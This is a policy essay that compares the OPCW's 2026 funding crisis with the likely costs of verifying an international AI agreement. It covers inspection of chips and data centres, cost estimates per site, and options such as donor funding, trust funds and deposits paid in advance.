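The members had taken one step towards steadier funding for the Syria work. The Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the 2025 conference, welcomed the first inclusion of a "Syria Special Fund" in the proposed budget. Sharing the cost among all members protects the work from donors who lose interest but exposes it to members who do not pay their dues, which turned out to be the greater danger in 2026.

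At the November 2026 conference Britain supported a revised budget for 2027 that set money aside for Syria and raised the number of industry inspections from 210 in 2026 to 241. The Executive Council had backed it unanimously. But a budget only authorises spending, and members had also approved the 2026 budget.

### Depending on one payer

The OPCW's reserve was less than half of the United States' yearly dues, so the organisation could not cover a missed payment by its largest contributor. A reserve of €17 million would have covered a full year of American non-payment, provided that everyone else paid on time. Members would have had to contribute the extra €9 million once, and replace whatever the United States never paid back.

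The other members could also have covered the American debt directly. Their own dues came to about €63 million, so €13.6 million more would have raised them by 22 per cent. No government was obliged to do this, and the others may have feared that Washington would conclude it need not pay.

The United States could afford to pay its arrears of about $15 million, a third of what it had spent on destroying 16 tons of agent in Albania. It gave almost no explanation for not paying. HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*, a Japanese news page, reports that a State Department spokesman, answering questions on 24 November, would not discuss specific payments to the OPCW but said that the United States cared about both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget. The page put the arrears in the context of President Donald Trump's wider cuts to international bodies, which he accuses of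 waste.

The arrears are hard to reconcile with the State Department's view of the work. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, pointed out that the department had described two leading nonproliferation agencies, presumably including the OPCW, as directly advancing American national security.

The United States has told other organisations what it wants in return for its money. On 1 December the American ambassador to the UN's food agencies threatened to withhold funding from the Food and Agriculture Organization unless it cancelled the appointment of a new inspector general, according to The Straits Times' *US threatens to withhold funding from UN food agency over disputed appointment*. The United States pays 22 per cent of that organisation's dues. It had made no comparable public demand of the OPCW, so Dallafior had nothing obvious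 to concede in return for payment.

The convention takes away a member's vote once it owes two full years of contributions, but that penalty was also remote. If the €13.6 million was all that the United States owed, it could pay nothing throughout 2027 and still owe only 1.8 years' worth, so it would keep its vote until 2028. Syria had regained its own vote less than five months earlier, and its government was asking the conference for a timetable to finish the inspections and destruction. No American payment had been reported by 2 December.

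## 2023–2026: What verifying AI agreements would cost, and who might not pay

No agreement on AI lets international inspectors check what a government or company is doing with it. Nobody has had to pay for such inspections, so their cost can only be estimated from draft treaties and technical studies. Inspecting data centres would probably take a large permanent staff, and in November 2026 the OPCW could no longer afford to send out the staff it had.

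### Where talks stand in late 2026

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed another, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe both statements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI far better than humans at every mental task.

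Governments have not gone nearly as far. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two official texts are otherwise nearly identical in the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

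On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet once more in Miami in December, but they still disagreed about American limits on selling AI chips to China (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

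None of these steps would let one country's inspectors into the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path to a treaty, in which governments begin with joint declarations and hotlines, then test ways of verifying limits, and finally accept full inspections. The United States and China are near the start of that path. The first stage also includes research on verification methods, so somebody would have to start paying for that research well before inspections began.

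### What inspectors would do

The institute's draft would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than developers used for some models near the state of the art in 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, a new technical body would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are used for.

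The proposed agreement would first require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

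At the declared sites, inspectors would install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already works in a similar way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in place around the world.

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not what it is computing. Operators would therefore declare each job, and inspectors would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. If the technical body could not check a site well enough by any method, the operator would have to switch the chips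 off.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This would be easier because only a few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

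The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms could make a small number of chips dangerous. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Any member could request a challenge inspection, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it. A government would then have 24 hours to open the site and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

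Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, looked at how to check many possible rules, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually work without the others:

1. Security features built into the chips record what they do.
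2. Devices on the network cables copy the data that chips send each other, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure electricity use and similar signals, and inspectors repeat part of the work on computers that both sides trust.
4. Whistleblowers report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Governments use their own intelligence agencies.

The last three could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The first three could provide stronger evidence, but cheats could probably get around them until engineers solve many problems.

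### One-off and yearly costs

The table sorts the work in the two proposals into spending that happens once and spending that returns every year.

| Task | One-off | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Finding existing clusters, moving small ones, making room for them at monitored sites | Updating the register, observing transfers, challenge inspections |
| Watching data centres | Cameras, sensors, seals, stronger physical security | Inspectors on site, repairs, reviewing the recordings |
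| Checking how chips are used | Developing secure chips, network devices and sensors; building trusted computers; replacing insecure chips | Repeating declared work, output lost from slowed or idle chips |
| Tracking production | Setting up monitoring at chip factories | Inspectors at factories, following chips to their destination |
| Checking research | National agencies, secure reporting channels | Interviews, auditors, intelligence work |

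None of the draft's 15 articles estimates any of these costs. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), discusses the cost of limiting the connections between chips but gives no figures. Developing the monitoring hardware would probably be cheap, because engineers could adapt existing technology. Physical security could be expensive, depending on how much a site needs. A data centre might also have to stop generating images, because that moves a lot of data, and losing the service would be costly.

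Suppose the technical body keeps one American and one Chinese inspector at a site at all times. A year has 8,760 hours, and an inspector who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them, so each post needs about five people and the site needs about ten. If each inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the site costs $2 million a year. By this rough estimate, a hundred such sites would cost $200 million a year, roughly twice the OPCW's whole regular budget for 2026.

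The inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the chips at a large site. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s are worth roughly $310 million, and the inspectors would cost less than 1 per cent of that a year. At a site with 100 chips, worth about $3 million, they would cost about two-thirds of the chips' value every year, because much of the cost is fixed, as it was with Albania's small stockpile.

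The draft deals with this by setting different rules for large and small sites. Owners could convert data centres with more than 10,000 H100s into monitored facilities without moving the chips. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Leaving chips idle could cost much more than posting inspectors. If a chip has a useful life of four years, 10,000 of them lose about $78 million in value each year whether or not anyone uses them. Switching them off for a month would waste about $6.5 million, enough to pay for inspectors at the site for more than three years. On the same assumptions, posting inspectors at a cluster of fewer than about 250 chips would cost more than leaving the chips off.

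Delay is therefore a serious risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop ideal security features for chips, though weaker versions might take only months. They think refitting existing chips could take one to two years. Until then, a site would need people present or would have to shut down. A government that wanted to keep the total cost low would have good reason to fund hardware research early and train inspectors before the agreement took effect.

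### What the draft treaty says about paying

Article III of the draft funds the technical body through yearly dues paid only by members of its Executive Council. At first these would be the United States and China, which would decide how to split the bill. In the OPCW, by contrast, all 193 members owe dues. Most advanced AI development is centred in these two countries, so the states with the most to inspect would pay for most of the inspections, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention intended.

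The arrangement would protect poor members from a yearly bill, but it would make the technical body depend on two governments. The Council would adopt the budget by consensus, so either one could block it. If they split the cost evenly and one stopped paying, the body would lose half its income. In 2026 the OPCW had to plan to halt its operations after losing about a quarter of its income.

The United States and China would also each run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, so each would spend more than its dues. The technical body would have to give them everything it learned. This probably makes payment more reliable, because each government would be buying information about its main rival.

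Other costs have no assigned payer. Every member would have to find its own clusters, set up or assign an agency to oversee research, protect whistleblowers and keep its register up to date. A government could ask for outside help in finding chips, but no article provides money for it. The articles also leave open who would buy the cameras and locks for a private data centre, or pay to move a university's small cluster across the country.

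Owners would keep their chips, but the draft's articles include no compensation for moving costs, slower connections or time the chips spend switched off. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use the Takings Clause of its constitution, which requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, to bring chips together. In that case American taxpayers would compensate American owners. The notes include no equivalent for owners in other countries, and a government with little money could face claims from foreign companies much richer than it is.

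The benefit to members would be access to technology, not money. They could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval and keep using them under supervision, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. This is a strong incentive for a country that plans to build data centres, but it may not justify the cost of a new agency for a government with no such plans. A member that later left the treaty would have to send its covered clusters abroad or have them permanently disabled.

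Baker and colleagues name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as possible funders of the research that has to come first, and suggest that companies could volunteer for pilot programmes. This funding would pay for inventing the devices, but buying them for hundreds of sites and staffing those sites would take far more money.

### States with little money and few data centres

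Nobody has yet asked a government to pay for AI inspections, so the evidence about which governments might refuse comes from what they own, what they have said and how they have behaved under other treaties.

A poor state with no cluster above the 16-chip limit would have nothing to register and no site to monitor, so it would pay only the salaries of a few officials to watch chip sales and answer questions from abroad. Once it had a cluster above the limit, keeping inspectors at that site for a year would cost, on the figures above, more than 350 times what Albania owed the OPCW in dues for 2007. The state would very likely be unable to pay this, and moving its chips to a monitored site in another country would be far cheaper than paying for inspectors at home.

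Outsiders could judge such a claim more easily than the United States could judge Russia's in the 1990s, because the register that inspectors need would also show what a government had bought. A state that owned 10,000 H100s would have spent about $310 million on them at 2025 prices, and could hardly argue that it could not afford $2 million a year. The draft would also let governments check the register against chip makers' sales records, although a state could hide some purchases by buying through a middleman.

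The register would be a poor guide to wealth where the chips belonged to someone else.

### States that host other people's chips

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule suggests that American officials think these five countries have, or could soon have, enough computing power to matter. They range from rich Singapore to much poorer Indonesia, so income alone would be a bad guide to who should pay.

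Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. Under the draft, Malaysia would have to register the chips and admit inspectors, because the site is in its jurisdiction. But the owner earns the rent, the Chinese company gets the computing, and the American and Chinese governments want the information. Malaysia gets some jobs and tax revenue. It might reasonably think it should not pay, even if it could. P, as used earlier, would then be low for reasons that have little to do with Malaysia's budget.

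The institute's draft assigns the work by territory alone, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention also binds a weapon's owner. This is simpler for inspectors, who need access from only one government, but it puts the burden on the host state, which may gain least.

A host with large sites could recover the money by charging the operators. A fee of $2 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with $310 million of chips in one building. If a host could charge this fee but chose not to, perhaps for fear of losing the business to a neighbour, it would be unwilling to pay rather than unable. A host with only small sites would find it harder to charge operators, because the same fee could drive them out.

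Hosts may also benefit from verification. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they could replace broad export bans with narrower rules, and American companies might sell more. Malaysia might well pay for inspectors if that made the chips easier to get, and the American exporters would have a reason to contribute too.

Taiwan makes most of the processors, so inspectors would have to work in its factories, but many governments do not recognise it as a state and it might be unable to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could afford to contribute, but somebody would have to arrange a way for it to pay.

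### Rich states that object

The United States could pay for its share of almost any inspection system, but its government has said it does not want international rules. On 19 November Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. In the same speech he said AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, but he did not mention cost. A foreign offer to pay for the inspectors would not change such a position, just as American money did not keep Libya in its contract in 2007.

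A state can accept inspection and still not pay its share of the cost. The United States let OPCW inspectors watch its destruction plants around the clock for years, but in 2026 it left most of its dues unpaid. It might also consent to inspection under an AI agreement and then fail to pay its share. That would be worse under the institute's draft than it was for the OPCW, because the draft starts with only two payers.

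China's position is less clear. Xi has called for more cooperation on AI, which he described as a "symphony" instead of a solo performance by one country, but he might still refuse to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. Even Scher and colleagues, who want such a treaty, wrote that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to stop developing AI.

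Some of the reluctance is about secrets. A data centre may hold military plans, customers' data or the code of an expensive model, and an inspector who can check what a chip is doing might also be able to steal from it. The draft would allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. RAND's researchers put a lot of effort into methods that would reveal only whether a rule was being kept, but these methods are largely unfinished. Funding them could make inspection less intrusive and so overcome some objections that funding inspectors would not, though it would not help with a government that wanted no limits at all.

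### Money that already exists

Some public money already goes to related problems. In 2024 the US State Department offered $4 million in grants under a notice called *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. The concern was that AI models used to look for new medicines can also suggest poisons as strong as nerve agents. The money came from the department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, whose work includes removing and destroying other countries' weapons.

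The department planned up to three 24-month awards. Recipients could look for weaknesses in the models and their training data, test safeguards, write international guidelines, run exercises with foreign governments and companies, and build tools that detect illicit chemical or biological activity. None of the listed objectives involved checking whether a state was keeping an agreement. On the figures above, the whole $4 million would pay for inspectors at one data centre for two years.

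Applicants did not have to contribute their own money, though they were welcome to. The notice listed 12 countries where the work might take place, including Britain, Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. India was the only one with a low average income. The list makes sense for a programme about advanced chemistry, but a fund for states that could not afford AI inspections would need a very different one.

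China has made offers aimed more directly at poorer countries. In July 2026 Xi promised to help developing nations build their AI abilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran.

Donated chips could eventually increase the cost of verification, because inspectors would have to visit any country that received enough to build a large cluster. A donor could fund monitoring when it supplies the chips, which would be easier than finding the money after the data centre had opened. A country that only rents computing power on a platform abroad has no new site of its own for inspectors to visit.

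## How donor payment could work for AI verification

Foreign governments used five arrangements for chemical disarmament that might also work for AI verification. Donors hired their own contractors, small donors paid through larger ones, an international organisation ran a trust fund, governments lent ships and staff, and the European Union tried to let Syria pay from its own frozen money. Nobody has used any of these for an AI agreement, so this section's claims about how they would work there are inferences from the chemical cases, unless attributed to a named author.

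### What a donor would be paying for

Unlike weapons destruction, chip monitoring has no natural end. The American project in Albania cost over $45 million and finished once the incinerator had burned 16 tons of agent. At a rough estimate of $2 million a year per site, the same money would keep inspectors at one data centre for about 22 years. Donors can keep paying for a long time, and have given or pledged about €6 million a year for the OPCW's work in Syria since 2015. But chemical attacks kept Syria in the news, and a parliament would have little reason to renew funding for inspections at a data centre where nothing goes wrong.

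Chips also earn money, whereas most old chemical weapons were worth little to their owners. If a site rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each and customers use them half the time, it takes in about $88 million a year, more than 40 times the cost of its inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expected the cost of complying with national rules to be a small fraction of what the largest developers spend.

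That income often goes to a company, whereas the chemical weapons belonged to governments. A donor that paid for inspectors might only be saving a rich company a minor expense, so it would need to ask what the company could pay before asking what the host government could. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl 2024) compared the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimated that one enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. Charging about 45 leading AI companies some $200,000 each for audits would raise roughly $10 million, or between 2 and 20 per cent of that cost.

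Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI verification than it was at Shchuch'ye, where the contractors mainly had to learn how old shells were built. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor could learn from a data centre: how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Usage reports alone could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software.

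Inspectors' work would be harder to define, too. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They add that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely apply, but AI changes every 6 to 24 months. A donor that bought monitoring equipment would probably have to replace some of it well before it wore out.

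### A donor's own contractor

In an AI agreement modelled on Shchuch'ye, the United States might hire a company to install and maintain cameras, power meters and network devices in another country's data centres. This would suit a government that accepts monitoring but lacks money or engineers, as Albania did, but not one like Libya's, which could pay and disliked having Americans involved.

The donor would need to see invoices, the installed equipment and enough of the building to confirm that the cameras covered every chip. Its contractor would learn the layout of the site and how the chips were connected. If a Chinese company rented those chips, China would probably object. It might also distrust evidence from devices an American contractor had installed.

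Governments do let rivals inspect them directly. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government accepted the other's inspectors partly because it could send its own. Malaysia would not get to send inspectors to the United States in return for accepting an American contractor in Kuala Lumpur.

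A fixed limit on the donor's payment, like the one agreed for Shchuch'ye in 2007, would discourage the host from adding costs. The parties would also need to agree on liability. A dispute over liability held up Italy's money for Pochep for years. With AI verification, if a monitoring device failed and cut off a data centre's customers, the losses could exceed the value of the contract.

### Small donors behind a large one

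Canada sent its money for a Russian railway through Britain because Britain already had a treaty with Russia. A small state with one or two data centres would also benefit if its donors paid through one government, since its few officials would have to negotiate only with that government.

Using a lead donor would also limit how many foreigners learned sensitive details. The lead donor would need the same access as a contractor, but the others could rely on receipts and confirmation that the equipment was working. Limiting access mattered less in Russia, where the details of a railway had no commercial value.

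Small donors to chemical weapons destruction in Russia chose items such as a bridge or a substation, which had one price and a completion date. That approach fits inspectors' salaries less well because they are a continuing expense. A lead donor could instead offer shares in a fixed term of inspections. For example, five governments could each pay $400,000 a year for five years to cover one site. But if the lead donor left, the others would lose both their access and the people running the project, and few of them could replace it.

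### A trust fund run by the inspecting agency

A trust fund suits a host that would admit international inspectors but not another government's contractors. It also suits a host that thinks it should not pay because others get the benefits. Donors would receive financial and progress reports, as they did for Syria, and would not need to see the site.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also found that international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. Remote monitoring fits AI well because chips run all the time. But the host's secrets would be safe only if the agency kept them confidential, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the agency would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China.

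Such a fund can fail even when donors pay into it, as the OPCW's did in 2026 because of unpaid membership dues. Curl warns that voluntary contributions can also stop, and advises that an AI body should be able to do its core work without them. An AI trust fund would also have to pay a realistic share of headquarters costs, and 7 per cent for administration would probably be too little.

A waiver can sometimes replace a donor. Curl describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, temporarily suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis in 2011, so that Greece could keep funding its own research institutes without being expelled. A waiver works when one of many members has a short emergency, but it would not work for either of the draft treaty's two payers.

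### Equipment and staff instead of cash

Help in kind suits a host that has some money but no specialists, or one that would rather choose its equipment than admit a foreign company. Some of this help requires little access, such as satellite images, which a donor can supply without entering the country. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, and suggest checking buildings against their plans to make sure they have no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

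Staff may be the most valuable thing a donor can contribute. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency on an ordinary budget could hardly match those salaries, but a government or company could lend it staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready, so lent staff would be most useful in the first years. The host would have to consider where a borrowed engineer would work next, particularly if it was for a competitor.

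Devices raise a similar problem. The host may fear that a donated sensor collects more than it should, and a rival government may fear that it gives false readings. To address both fears, the donor could supply 20 identical devices. The host would pick ten at random to install, and experts from the rival government would take the other ten apart. The experts would have a good chance of detecting tampering if the donor had altered every device, but if it had altered only one, there would be an even chance that the bad device was in the data centre.

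Daley proposes a broader test, which he calls "filterability". The inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to trust them. He says it is still a conjecture that this can work against a hostile state.

Rivals could build the devices together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that verification research may be suitable for such cooperation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating that dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Joint research on sensors would not commit either government to a limit on AI, so it might be acceptable even in a dialogue that is not an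 arms control negotiation.

A donor that lends equipment or staff can also end up paying for delays caused by others, as governments did while their ships waited for Syria's chemicals. A donor that lends ten engineers pays them whether or not the host has given them access.

### Frozen assets, or a deposit in advance

The frozen assets arrangement is meant for governments that can pay but refuse. The country holding the money would need only the agency's invoices, not access to the site. The European Union's attempt to use Syria's frozen assets failed because Syria still had to agree to each payment. The arrangement would help even less with AI, because likely hosts of large data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore, have no national reserves frozen under sanctions.

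A better version would collect the money before any dispute. A buyer of advanced chips could deposit the cost of monitoring them for their working lives before the seller shipped them. For 10,000 H100s, four years of inspectors at $2 million a year would cost $8 million, less than 3 per cent of the roughly $310 million that the chips cost in 2025. The agency could draw on the deposit each year without asking permission, so the buyer could not later withhold the money.

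Buyers might accept such a condition to get access to chips. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI rules should be able to import the most advanced chips, and he regards this access as a main incentive to join. But a deposit would not cover smuggled chips or chips that owners already had. It also would not work for small clusters, where the inspectors would cost more than the chips.

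### Two data centres and three ways to pay

The figures in this example are invented, except for the chip price and the rough cost of inspectors given earlier. A middle-income country hosts one data centre with 10,000 H100s and another with 2,000. Monitoring them takes 20 inspectors at $200,000 each, or $4 million a year. Repairs and the review of recordings cost another $1 million, and the agency's planning and support at headquarters cost $1 million more, for a total of $6 million a year.

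Suppose members share the cost, the agency monitors 100 sites for $300 million a year, and this country's dues are 0.2 per cent of the total.

| Who pays | Host's yearly bill | Paid by others | Inspectors at the two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | $6.0 million | Nothing | 20 |
| All members, through dues | $0.6 million | $5.4 million | 20 |
| Trust fund | Nothing | $6.0 million | 20 |
| Trust fund after losing a quarter of its income | Nothing | $4.5 million | 12 |
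| The same, with the host filling the gap | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | 20 |

A host that had to pay the full bill could recover it by charging operators $500 a year per chip, or less than 6 cents an hour. That is a small part of the $2 rental price assumed above, so the bill need not be a hardship for a host with large sites.

Sharing the cost cuts the host's bill by 90 per cent, to $600,000, but the host would owe the same amount if it had no data centres. Curl prefers to link dues to the benefit each member gets. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. If the AI agency charged by the number of monitored sites, the host, with 2 of the 100, would owe 2 per cent of the budget, or $6 million. Charging by benefit would be fairer to countries without data centres, but the host would lose the 90 per cent saving.

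If the trust fund lost a quarter of its income, the whole $1.5 million would come out of the budget for inspectors, because headquarters and equipment would still cost $2 million. Ten of the 12 remaining inspectors could staff the larger site around the clock. The other two, one American and one Chinese, could cover a single eight-hour shift at the smaller site on 220 days a year, leaving it unstaffed for about 7,000 of the year's 8,760 hours.

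That is plenty of time to cheat. Scher and colleagues give an H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second, so 2,000 of them at full speed would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 140 hours. Real training is slower, but even a run at a third of that speed would take less than three weeks, and cameras alone would not reveal it.

Under the draft, the operator would have to switch off chips that inspectors could not check properly. On the earlier assumptions, the 2,000 chips lose about $15.5 million in value each year, so switching them off whenever the site was unstaffed would waste about $12 million of that. The operator would lose less by paying the missing $1.5 million itself. A trust fund for sites of this size would therefore be much safer if the operator had agreed beforehand to cover any shortfall.

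### The case for donor funding

The strongest argument for donors is that they could bring in states that would otherwise stay out. If even one country hosts chips without inspectors, companies from every other country can train models there unseen. Each new member therefore makes the agreement more valuable to the rest, and $6 million a year is very little for the United States or China to spend on that.

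Without donor funding, poor countries that cannot afford approved monitoring could lose access to the technology if only states with such monitoring can buy chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports the criticism that arrangements led by a club of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, as critics say the nuclear system did. Paying the poorer members' inspection costs would weaken that criticism, though it would not give them a say in the rules.

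Access to chips may be enough of an incentive without donor money. If a country would join anyway to get them, donors would only be covering a cost that operators could easily bear. Large sites could probably bear it, but a university or a small company with a few dozen chips is less likely to. Donors could pay to move those chips to a shared site, which is a single expense with a clear end, like the ones that governments and foundations were willing to fund in Russia.

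### The case against it

**States may hold out for payment.** A government that would have paid its own costs has a reason to wait once it sees others receiving help. The possessor of an old stockpile could wait for years and lose little, but a country that delays an AI agreement would give up chips that its companies want to use. Donors could also discourage waiting by announcing that they would pay only for countries below a certain income and for clusters below a certain size.

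**Donors may gain leverage.** Curl reports that voluntary contributions make up more than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget, and that some observers thought it declared COVID-19 an emergency too slowly for fear of losing China's money. An AI agency would have to make decisions that angered China or the United States. Curl also describes proposals by legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any one donor's share, and decide in advance which conditions donors may attach.

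If no donor could give more than a quarter of the fund's income, losing one would reduce that income by at most a quarter, as in the example above. But such a cap would have blocked the Albanian project, because the United States paid for nearly all of it and nobody else was offering to.

The donor could also be a company. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter that its writer drafted with an AI model and posted on a personal website, urges the AI developer Anthropic to put up about $1 billion to start a verification agency. That would fund the hypothetical 100-site agency for a little over three years. The letter acknowledges the danger of a company funding its own inspectors, and suggests holding the money in escrow until other contributors join and making a contribution a condition of recognition as a legitimate developer. A payment required of every developer is closer to a licence fee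 than a gift. This is probably an advantage, because no single company could then threaten to stop giving.

**Money may stop when a donor's politics change.** Congress froze construction money for Shchuch'ye for two years, and in 2026 the United States left most of its OPCW dues unpaid. The Russian shells stayed where they were during the freeze, so the plant could still destroy them later. Restoring the money later cannot repair a gap in AI monitoring in the same way. Daley cautions that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model.

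The best protection is to collect the money early, through deposits or multi-year contributions, and to keep a reserve. The host and its operators could also agree to take over the payments if donors withdrew. These measures would make donor funding less like the chemical cases, in which most governments approved money a year at a time or pledged it and paid later.

### The view that AI arms control is itself a mistake

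Some critics would oppose an AI agreement no matter who paid to verify it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They think China wants limits because it is behind and slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They want the United States to deny China and its allies advanced chips, cloud computing, software and talent.

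They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. This is a serious warning about enforcement, but more money for inspectors would not have changed the outcome in the 1930s, and it would not force Washington or Beijing to act on a report of violations now. Curl similarly thinks that political feasibility is probably a bigger obstacle than funding to an AI body that enforces standards.

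Dodge and Hochberg also call verification almost impossible between adversaries, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with nothing for an inspector to see. They are right about finished models, but training a large one is different because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, found that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verifying some of those rules would need major investment in devices that do not yet exist at scale. A limit on training might be checkable, while a ban on misuse probably would not be.

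Their warning about President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme applies more directly to donors. The programme shared nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of it ended up in weapons projects. A donor would take a similar risk by giving a country chips in return for accepting inspectors, but not by giving it cameras and seals, which add nothing to its computing power.

Even a government that followed Dodge and Hochberg's advice would have some use for paid monitoring abroad. They complain that export controls leak, citing three men charged with fraud in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips and Chinese organisations that sought the same chips through cloud services. To stop such leaks, the United States would need to know where its chips were and who was using them in countries with which it had no dispute. It could pay its own contractor to find out, without a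 treaty with China. Malaysia, for example, would have to admit American monitors without Chinese inspectors beside them, and might lose Chinese customers.
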